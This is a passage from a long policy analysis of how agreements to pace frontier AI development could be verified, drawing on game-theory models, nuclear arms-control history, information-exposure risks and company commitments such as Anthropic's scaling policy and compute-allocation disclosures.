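A sensible government would not restart after every finding. If it restarts, it gets a race worth 1.0 whether or not the accusation is true. If it waits, it gets 2.5 if the other country is innocent and 0.6 if it is guilty. Restarting is better only if the government is at least

(C − R)/(C − S) = 1.5/1.9 = 79%

sure that the other country has cheated.

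Successful deterrence makes that level of confidence harder to reach, because the rarer cheating becomes, the more reliable the evidence has to be. Suppose inspectors would catch 32% of breakouts and falsely report one time in eight when there is none, and a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating. After a finding, the government should be only about 12% sure of the rival's guilt, and it would wait. For it to be 79% sure, the chance of a false finding would have to be below 0.5%. A cheater who knows this can deny everything and wait for its rival to hesitate. Inspectors therefore have a good reason to combine methods that are unlikely to fail at the same time, and governments have a reason to agree beforehand on what will count as proof.

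Mistakes would do even more harm under a threat of sabotage, because a government can call off a restart more easily than it can undo an attack on a data centre. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on countries observing each other's progress, and that reliable observation is harder than those who proposed it acknowledge.

### Other costs and other countries

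Gan's monitoring cost covers resources such as staff and equipment but not the secrets that inspections expose. Friedman argues that even Plan A's supposedly trustless checks require each country to trust the other not to use them to collect intelligence. If the harm from exposure equaled the monitoring cost for each country, including it would double the total, and no agreement would be possible in Gan's example, even at the start.

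The model also has only two countries. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, say the deal would begin with the United States and China but eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Adding a member never makes Gan's conditions easier to meet, because the monitoring has to deter the member most tempted to cheat and impose no more burden than the least willing member will accept. But if a country left out of the deal kept advancing, the members would fall behind it even if none of them cheated, and the pause would be worth less to all of them.

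Even when Gan's conditions hold, both countries may race, since racing is still each country's best response if the other races. With the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, pausing makes sense for a government only if it is certain that its rival will pause too. With the most monitoring that both will pay for at the start, it needs to be only 36% sure, but the monitoring then costs as much as the pause is worth.

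A realistic agreement would have to fall between these extremes. If each government is 75% sure of the other, inspectors must catch 36% of breakouts instead of 32%. With the same limit on spending, the necessary window rises to 7.95 months, and the agreement holds only until about month 14.6. Gan expects repeated renewals to make cooperation easier, because each government would have future gains to protect. However, the model covers only one round of decisions at a time.

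## What arms control shows about checking and exposure

Governments have argued about arms inspections for a century, and that history is a rough test of both sides of the dispute over compute. If checking makes restraint possible, agreements should have appeared when inspectors or satellites got better, but if checking only confirms restraint that governments already want, agreements should have followed changes in politics, however good the inspectors were. The same history bears on Friedman's objection that a rival could use inspections to collect intelligence.

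### The test-ban talks of 1963

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. In an earlier letter to Khrushchev, President Kennedy wrote that the United States had come down from between 12 and 20 inspections to between 8 and 10, and that he had hoped for a similar move from the Soviet figure of two or three. The two sides also disagreed about what they had already said. In April 1963 American diplomats had instructions to deny, if asked, that Washington had ever meant to suggest it would accept two to four inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's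 *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*.

Governments had to decide how much secret testing they could tolerate, since seismology did not supply the figures of three or seven inspections. Suppose that instruments left 70 tremors a year unexplained, that ten of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 37% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have a 68% chance. If there was only one secret test, the chances would be 4% and 10%. Three inspections might therefore deter a country that needed a series of tests, but even seven would do little to deter a country that needed only one.

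The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in the summer of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance, but it did not ban underground tests.

Kennedy named a test ban as a priority in a message to Khrushchev on 28 October 1962, as the Cuban missile crisis was ending (the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reprints the message). Problems with verification then helped determine how much testing the treaty banned. They may not fully explain why it fell short of a full ban, because both countries went on testing underground for almost thirty years and their weapons designers wanted to. Daley describes how American opponents of a full ban used a real technical doubt. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern,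 but nobody knew how practical this was. Opponents assumed that it would be easy, supporters pointed to the difficulty and the risk of getting caught, and the science did not settle whose standard was right.

### Six decades of nuclear inspections

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well nuclear inspections have worked under three kinds of agreement: treaties under which countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) weapons, and test bans. The strongest widely used system for each kind has had no known major failure. At most a few attempts at serious violations under these systems are known, and all of them came to light.

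That record is encouraging but limited. If there were three attempts, a system that caught only half of all violations would still have a one in eight chance of catching all three. The record would also omit any attempt that nobody discovered.

Weaker systems did fail. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checked the nuclear material that governments had declared, and they repeatedly missed undeclared sites. Iraq came close to building a weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. The programmes they missed all ended before producing a weapon, either because someone discovered them or the government gave up. Iraq's near success persuaded governments to adopt new rules that let inspectors investigate suspect sites much more easily.

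This history is a warning for compute, because governments that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons first accepted weak inspections, and accepted stronger ones only after learning that the weak ones had missed something important. Baker finds that all of the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the long-range missiles that mattered more to them. Baker therefore recommends building a limited system for AI chips early, with powers that governments can extend quickly once they want to. That is sensible as long as the first big failure is survivable, as it was with Iraq.

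Detection has not always led to restraint either. American intelligence found that Russia was developing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States made the accusation public in 2014 and left the treaty five years later, when the missile was already in service. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that such delays are part of a pattern, and that the United States tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have stopped because it wants to protect the process.

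In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues at Uppsala University tried to measure how demanding inspection systems are by scoring 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The score is based on the inspection methods in each agreement, how far inspectors can go, whether inspections happen automatically, how many stages of a weapon's life they cover, whether the inspectors are independent, and what the text says about satellites and other national means of checking. The first four carry the most weight.

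| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet long-range weapons) | 58.69 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (reconnaissance flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

On average, agreements about high-risk weapons score 13.97 points higher than those about low-risk ones, so governments check more closely when more is at stake. But biological weapons are very dangerous and get little checking, while Open Skies scores above the average for high-risk treaties. Wan and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explain such exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The superpowers' treaties score highly because each side could insist that the other accept the same intrusion.

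This gives limited support to the view that close verification follows from a wish for restraint. The team worked at a two-day event, chose the weights itself, and offered politics as an explanation without testing alternatives. The score also measures what a treaty's text provides for, and some of the results are odd. The Antarctic Treaty gets 17.35 although it opens every station on the continent to inspection at any time.

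High scores did not keep the agreements alive either. None of the top four is still working, though their inspectors had not become less capable. START I expired, the INF Treaty collapsed, the United States abandoned the Iran deal, and New START lapsed in 2026. Russia had already suspended its part in New START's inspections and data exchanges in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

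### Why good inspections can be unsafe

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state that is keeping its promises may still have good reason to shut inspectors out, because whatever shows them that it is not cheating may also show them how to attack it. They think the main mistake people make about arms control is to assume that a government with nothing to hide should welcome inspections, as most of the arguments so far have done.

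In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can secretly arm, and the other can respond with sanctions, an arms race or a war. Or the two can make a deal in which the first state stays unarmed and gets something in return. Inspections must reveal enough that the first state would not gain by cheating, which they call the transparency requirement, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather break the deal and use what it has learned, which is the security requirement. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness meets both.

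The prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, can show how this works. A government no longer gains by cheating once inspectors have a one-in-three chance of catching it in time. Suppose that a government that leaves the agreement and races gets the usual 1, plus 0.4 for every ten percentage points of that chance, because better inspections also reveal more of its rival's weaknesses. It will prefer the agreement, worth 3, as long as the chance of detection is no higher than one in two. The agreement can therefore hold if the chance is between one in three and one in two. But if the secrets are worth 0.8 for every ten points, a government would rather leave and race once the chance passes one in four, which is still too low to deter cheating. No agreement is then possible, even though both governments would prefer one to a race.

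If a state can learn enough from spies and satellites, nobody needs to let inspectors in and the problem does not arise. Coe and Vaynman's cases follow this pattern.

| Negotiation | Could rivals see enough from outside? | Would inspections have exposed too much? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes | Not needed | Limits without inspections |
| Armies and air forces, same period | No | Yes | No limits |
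| US–Soviet missile freeze, 1964 | No | Yes | No agreement |
| SALT I, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Not needed | Limits without inspections |
| INF Treaty, first talks, 1980–83 | No | Yes | No agreement |
| INF Treaty, second talks, 1985–87 | No | No, after a redesign | Treaty with inspections |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1991–2003 | No | Yes | No stable deal, then war |

A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. Aircraft were harder to track because factories that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have told the difference, as they had in Germany after the First World War, but Britain did not want them in its own depots. The Admiralty admitted in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. If France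 found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, argue that he obstructed them because he feared for his life. To be sure that he had no weapons, inspectors had to search his palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also ran his bodyguard. Most of the visits he obstructed were to these places. The CIA had agents in the inspection teams while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. A more common explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, but Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence for this.

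The INF talks show how a better inspection method can save a negotiation. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors wandering around its own factories. In the second round it proposed monitoring a single missile plant with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of any other missile made there. The Americans knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought they would catch enough.

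Coe and Vaynman read this as verification making restraint possible, but politics changed at the same time. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and the Soviet leadership decided that its generals were hiding incompetence more than military secrets. Vaynman's later book on the design of arms control, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives such changes more weight. According to New Books Network's summary, uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make agreements possible. SALT I is a clearer comparison, since the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but accepted similar limits once they could count silos by satellite. By then, however, the Soviet Union had also caught up with the United States, so a freeze no longer meant accepting inferiority.

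Coe and Vaynman prove that, in their model, two states would always make a deal if inspections revealed any cheating and nothing else, however tempting it was to cheat. This follows partly from their assumption that arms races and wars waste resources, so both sides can always gain from avoiding them. The model therefore excludes a state that expects to win an open race so completely that no deal could match it. The result holds even when the cheater could arm quickly and the other side could respond only slowly, because with perfect inspections the second state would be no worse off than if it had never signed. In an AI pause, however, the second state would be worse off if it had sent its researchers home and needed months to restart.

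### What inspectors would learn in a data centre

Some weapons are easy to count, but some technologies are hard to distinguish from ordinary industry. Daley borrows an example from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of how technology with civilian uses affects arms control. A missile silo is large, fixed in place and has no other purpose. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it is full of legitimate trade secrets.

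A large AI cluster has something in common with both. It is as hard to hide as a silo, but the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. To check that a training run stayed under a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. Daley points out that the answers would also show how fast the country could assemble computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do secret work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

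Technology that helps verification could also increase the risk of exposing secrets. Daley argues that the analytical tools that would help a verifier find a forbidden training run would also help it draw other conclusions from harmless-looking reports. From a year of compliance reports, a verifier might learn how often a laboratory starts new experiments. By combining them with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records, it might learn when the laboratory's next model is due. The inspected government also has to consider what a future AI system could extract from data the verifier has kept.

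Daley expects fear of spying and doubt about compliance to reinforce each other. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The agreement's opponents on the other side use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. A better monitoring system could therefore make agreement harder.

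Better analysis makes an agreement easier only if it increases what access reveals about cheating faster than what it reveals about everything else. In the first version of the example above, where an agreement was possible, doubling both would not change the prospects for agreement, because inspectors could do the same job with half the access. If better analysis doubled what access revealed about cheating but quadrupled what it revealed about everything else, an agreement would become impossible. If it doubled only what access revealed about cheating, there would be more room for agreement than before. The INF sensor was this last kind of improvement. Satellite images and hiring data reveal things with or without an agreement, so they matter here only insofar as inspection data make them more informative.

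Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that AI companies publish more about their compute, data and model designs. It argues that this would barely affect the balance between the United States and China, because most leading companies in both countries probably understand the general technical trends already. That is plausible for the science of AI, but it does not cover the location of military work or how much spare computing power a country could call on in a war, which are closer to what Britain was hiding in its depots. Even so, governments have revealed similar information before. Baker notes that almost every country has disclosed the locations of its nuclear energy facilities, and that the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

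A cruder way to reduce the need for access, which Coe and Vaynman mention in passing, is to ban a technology altogether. The powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would then have had to tell a civilian lorry from an army one, but the cost to the economy would have been absurdly high. A ban on all large AI data centres would be similar. Spies and satellites could do much of the checking, and inspectors would need to know little about what the remaining computers were doing, but both countries would lose all the other uses of the data centres.

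### When knowing a rival's strength adds to the danger

Exposure might be harmful even if nobody used the secrets to attack. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that teams racing to build AI could be more reckless when they knew more about one another.

In the model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster.

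The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. At µ = 4, teams can differ in capability by up to four times as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. With two teams and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Neither team knows any capability, even its own | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
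| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, since it probably needs luck to win. The winner is then reckless only when both teams are weak, which is rare if µ is large. When both capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety level on the size of its lead. It can be careful if it is far ahead, but it reduces safety to stay in front if its rival is close behind, however capable both teams are.

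The result depends on how much the teams dislike each other. With e at 0.5 and µ at 1, openness lowers the chance of disaster from 56%, when each team knows only its own capability, to 42%, when both capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues also concede in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

Their model assumes that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption and allow for luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

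e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is what they call decisiveness. It describes how reliably a small lead wins, which is separate from how much winning is worth. At m = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning. At m = 6 it gives 65%.

Public knowledge of both states' capabilities now has two effects. It eases the pressure to cut corners if the states turn out to be far apart, because the follower has little chance of winning and the leader little risk of losing, but it leads them to cut back on safety if they turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger only when the race is very decisive. In their main example, where enmity is high, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6. Below that, cutting corners adds so little to the chance of winning that even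 close rivals are fairly careful. The race also becomes more dangerous in their model when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, since each side then controls only part of the risk.

History suggests that revealing a country's capabilities can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted about his missile factories, the US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build missiles. The Soviet Union turned out to have only four in 1961, when the United States had 40. Better information earlier might have prevented some of the rush. But the United States also learned from the public launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 that it had a close rival in space, and it sped up a programme that President Eisenhower had not been hurrying. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in such secrecy that its rivals never started a race.

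The last of the four examples is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where most countries know they are far behind and don't try to catch up. Four chosen examples can only illustrate a model, and the missile race does not fit this one well. The model predicts that states relax when they learn that a gap is large, but after the United States discovered its tenfold lead in 1961, it went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

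Neither model includes an agreement. The states learn how capable their rivals are, but they cannot promise to be careful or check whether a rival is keeping such a promise. Armstrong and colleagues' model can show how much difference this makes. Take two teams that know they are equally capable, with e at 1. Each undercuts the other until neither takes any precautions, so disaster is certain and both get 0. If both kept to full safety instead, each would have an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. A team that secretly shaved off a sliver of safety would win almost 1. By the earlier formula for deterrence, full safety is stable if the chance of catching this and answering it in time is at least

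q* = (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0) = 1/2

So in the situation where knowing a rival's capability does the most harm, knowing whether it complies could prevent the disaster.

Compute is awkward to check because it is both what the promise covers and a large part of capability. A country that reports only that its largest training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations reveals mostly that it is complying, but one that reports the figure itself, say 9.7 × 10²⁵, also shows a rival how close it is to the limit and perhaps to the lead. Daley's scheme for advance notice of large runs sets no limit, so its reports would be almost entirely about capability. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning, that scheme would be calming if one country were well ahead or if luck mattered a lot, but risky if the two were nearly level and the slightest lead would decide the race.

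Governments can also exchange information that reveals little about their strength. The US–Chinese channel for AI incidents is one example. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described the proposal shortly before the two governments set up the channel, when it was meant for incidents that threatened national security. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) suggests sharing methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or escaping human control. A rival that runs these tests on its own models becomes safer without learning how capable the other side's models are.

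### Checking one thing and hiding the rest

Supporters of verification would address the problem of exposure by having machines confirm a few narrow claims and keep everything else private. The INF sensor did this at a missile plant, and the cryptographic and hardware methods described earlier all aim to do it in data centres.

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector standing next to a computer learns essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools. This gives computers an advantage over missile plants, because the designers of those tools can choose what inspectors find out. For work that is not very sensitive, the Initiative thinks such checks are already possible on a limited scale with recent Nvidia chips, but the most sensitive work would need serious investment in secure data centres. Lawfare is more optimistic, arguing that the approach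 tried by OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic could be used at scale today. However, all three organisations wanted that trial to succeed, unlike a government trying to cheat.

Daley asks for filterability, which would require more than good cryptography. The parties would need to separate the answer about compliance from everything else the monitoring system picked up, and the inspected side would need a way to check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole treaty.

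Yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if an inspector gets enough of them. An inspector who can ask whether a run exceeded any chosen limit can halve the range of possible sizes with each question by asking about the midpoint. Ten answers would narrow the range about a thousandfold, revealing the size of the run almost exactly. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them. They might also combine the answers from many sites so that nobody could track a single laboratory from week to week.

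With such rules, narrow claims would solve much of the problem at declared civilian data centres. A rival would learn where they were and roughly how much power they used, which it could mostly find out anyway. These claims would help much less with undeclared sites. If satellite images show what looks like a data centre on a military base, a zero-knowledge proof from another building can't show what it is, so inspectors have to be let in. The Iran deal had this difficulty. It covered reactors and centrifuge plants thoroughly but gave inspectors no routine access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because the United States might have used what inspectors saw to choose targets. Coe and Vaynman think a more intrusive deal might have been impossible.

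Narrow claims are also easiest to make about compute, and limits on compute become less reassuring as algorithms improve. The remedies are lower limits, tests of what models can do, and checks on researchers, and each brings inspectors closer to what laboratories and governments most want to hide. A capability test could report only "pass" or "fail", but a rival would learn from a "fail" that the country had built something dangerous and perhaps very valuable. Narrow claims will therefore probably protect secrets best in the early years of an agreement, and less well as the agreement has to cover more.

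Chinese and Western researchers have started to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation between rivals and examine how to turn broad aims into checkable claims. They describe three complementary ways to check such claims, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and are cautious about how soon any will be ready. They also discuss how the US and China could develop the tools jointly, since neither is likely to trust equipment that only the other has designed.

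People in the field most often cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent. Amodo and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) both propose it as a model. American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured a nuclear explosion at each. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Part of the suspicion arose because the rock under the main Soviet site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, which made Soviet explosions look larger from a distance than they were. The treaty came into force in 1990, with new inspection rules.

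The experiment followed a thaw in relations, so it does not prove that scientists can start one. But it removed an obstacle that goodwill alone could not have, because honest governments would still have misread the seismographs. Amodo also cites Project Vela, an American programme that began in 1959 and developed ways to detect nuclear tests from the ground and from space. The United States could start that work without anyone's agreement.

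For an AI equivalent, both countries might build a cluster together, run known jobs on it, including some forbidden ones, and compare what each checking method detected with the information it leaked. Daley would also have independent teams try to defeat the checks under conditions agreed beforehand, and would publish the range of uncertainty but not the methods used to evade them. If an opponent of a treaty later claimed that a cheater could hide a training run, both governments would have some idea of how hard that was.

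## Agreements between rival companies

Unlike competing countries, competing companies have a government above them that can make them keep their promises. An American court can order an AI developer to hand over its records, and a regulator can punish it without risking a war. But there are more companies than superpowers, and the law may forbid companies from agreeing to slow down.

### What a regulator adds

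The earlier prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. If a regulator catches half of all companies that race and imposes a penalty worth 3, the average payoff from racing falls by 1.5, whatever the competitor does.

| Prisoner's dilemma with an expected penalty of 1.5 | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

A company now does better to hold back whether it expects its competitor to hold back or race, so neither has to take the risk of going first. In this example, that requires an expected penalty above 1. Inspections between states could not make restraint the best choice in both cases.

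A regulator can also punish a company long after the violation, so the response window matters less. But the penalty has to be large compared with what the company could gain, and a company that expects to build AGI first may regard even a huge fine as a business expense. An order to stop the work might deter it more.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce limits within the United States today, without new technology. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that if penalties were harsh, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to check how a company divides its compute. The paper considers a company much less likely than a state to tamper physically with its own data centres, so the physical and cryptographic checks described earlier are less urgent.

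Staff are useful witnesses because they often know what the computers are doing and can leave for a competitor. If 200 employees knew about a violation and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would report it. In practice, the same loyalty or fear of dismissal might keep all of them quiet.

### More than two companies

Trust is harder to establish in a larger group. Suppose five companies play the earlier assurance game, and a single company that races leaves the others with the worst payoff. Each company has to be two-thirds sure that all four competitors will hold back before it does the same. If the competitors decide independently, a company that is 90% sure of each one is only 66% sure of all four, which is just too low. With ten companies, each would have to be about 96% sure of every other.

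Threatening to start racing again is a clumsier way to enforce an agreement among several companies, because carrying out the threat punishes those that kept the agreement along with the one that broke it, whereas a regulator can penalise the cheater alone.

### The request of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They said each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask it to slow anything down yet.

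The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included:

- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
- Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer
- Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI
- Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind
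- John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines

The companies themselves did not sign, though Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Almost four months later, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one yet knew what pacing would actually involve.

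Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma because any company that slows down alone risks defeat. But that risk fits an assurance game equally well, as does Vice President Vance's remark about China. The request doesn't settle which game the companies are in, since players in both would gain from a rule that bound everyone. Knowing what a company would do if it were sure that its competitors had slowed down would be more revealing, and Anthropic has published a partial answer.

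### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed the version that took effect on 8 July as current. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

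An appendix now contains three promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that have dramatically sped up AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
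| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Under the second promise, Anthropic would act like a player in an assurance game, who holds back once confident enough that the others will too. The first promise goes further, because Anthropic commits to using its lead for safety, whereas a leader in deadlock would use it to win.

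Neither promise proves what Anthropic would do. The policy is voluntary, and the company issued five versions of it between February and July 2026. A company that meant to race could make the same promises without changing its plans if it expected the conditions never to be met. The second condition is especially hard to meet, because one careless competitor would release Anthropic from its promise. If every company adopted that clause, they might all hold back, or they might all race, each correctly saying that the others had not held back.

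Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition has been met. Better verification would help, and would also make it harder for a company to use ignorance as an excuse.

Anthropic has also acted without waiting for its competitors. On 30 November it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is better evidence than a promise because it means giving up revenue from new models. Competitors can see that no new model has appeared, but not whether Anthropic's chips are training the next one. A company that stopped releasing models but kept improving them could come out of the pause further ahead.

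Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that caution can help a company against its rivals as well as hurt it. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, a company that restrains itself alone loses less than it would in the simple games, because its restraint attracts staff and perhaps customers. The evidence is one executive's account of his own company's strategy, and the effect is limited to practices that outsiders can see.

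### Competition law

A company can legally slow down on its own, but agreeing with its competitors to do so may be illegal. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products resembles a cartel's promise to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic has raised as a possibility. Good intentions may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

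Companies can generally lobby the government together, as their employees did in July, and then follow whatever rule it makes. Each can also adopt its own policy. Policies that openly depend on what competitors do are closer to an agreement, so lawyers may be wary of making them more specific.

The Institute for Progress wants regulators to confirm that AI companies may share intelligence about outsiders who copy their models' abilities. That would protect companies that exchange warnings, but not those that agree to slow down research. A limit imposed by the government would avoid most of this legal difficulty.

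### Disclosing how a company divides its compute

Any such limit needs a way to check what companies are doing. Lifland, who proposed the cap on research compute discussed earlier, wants companies to begin with verified compute allocation disclosures, the audited reports that such a cap would need. The auditor would have to confirm that the computers it can see are doing the reported work, and check for hidden ones.

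Lifland thinks nearly every plan for pacing AI needs verifiable claims about compute use, even plans that don't limit compute directly. One such plan would let companies automate their research only with models that are several months old.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a log in which a company would record every job's chip-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. The other entries would depend on the kind of work.

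| Kind of work | What the company also logs |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and data, and any jobs or AI agents that the work started |
| Serving customers | The model, the amount of text, and whether any of it goes into training |
| Using models internally | The same, plus any research jobs the model launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | The model, the amount of text, and the job it was monitoring |

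The company would also keep transcripts of its models' inputs and outputs, except where it had promised not to retain the data. It would convert all chip-hours to a common unit and estimate how much compute was idle.

AI systems and people would then classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen define capability research as any work that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experimenting on algorithms, preparing training data, training models and using models internally for any of these purposes. Safety research counts separately only if it does very little to improve capabilities.

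The public would see a summary, perhaps every two weeks, giving the share of compute in each category, the method, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects classified as something other than capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute for projects classified this way were really going to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

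Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports where false statements have legal consequences. They would start with the safety framework that the California law SB 53 requires, then move to financial filings or a dedicated regulation. They expect executives and directors who could be liable to check the figures carefully themselves. Executives might still lie, or employees might hide something from them.

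The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could certify private auditors or create an agency to do the audits. It also lists competitors' representatives as possible auditors, but they would be the most able to profit from any secrets they saw.

### A cut from 66% to 20%

Dean and Larsen illustrate the scheme with a company that cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%. According to the breakdown in a blog version of the proposal (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the 66% includes 2% of the company's total compute that serves customers but also produces training material.

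| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
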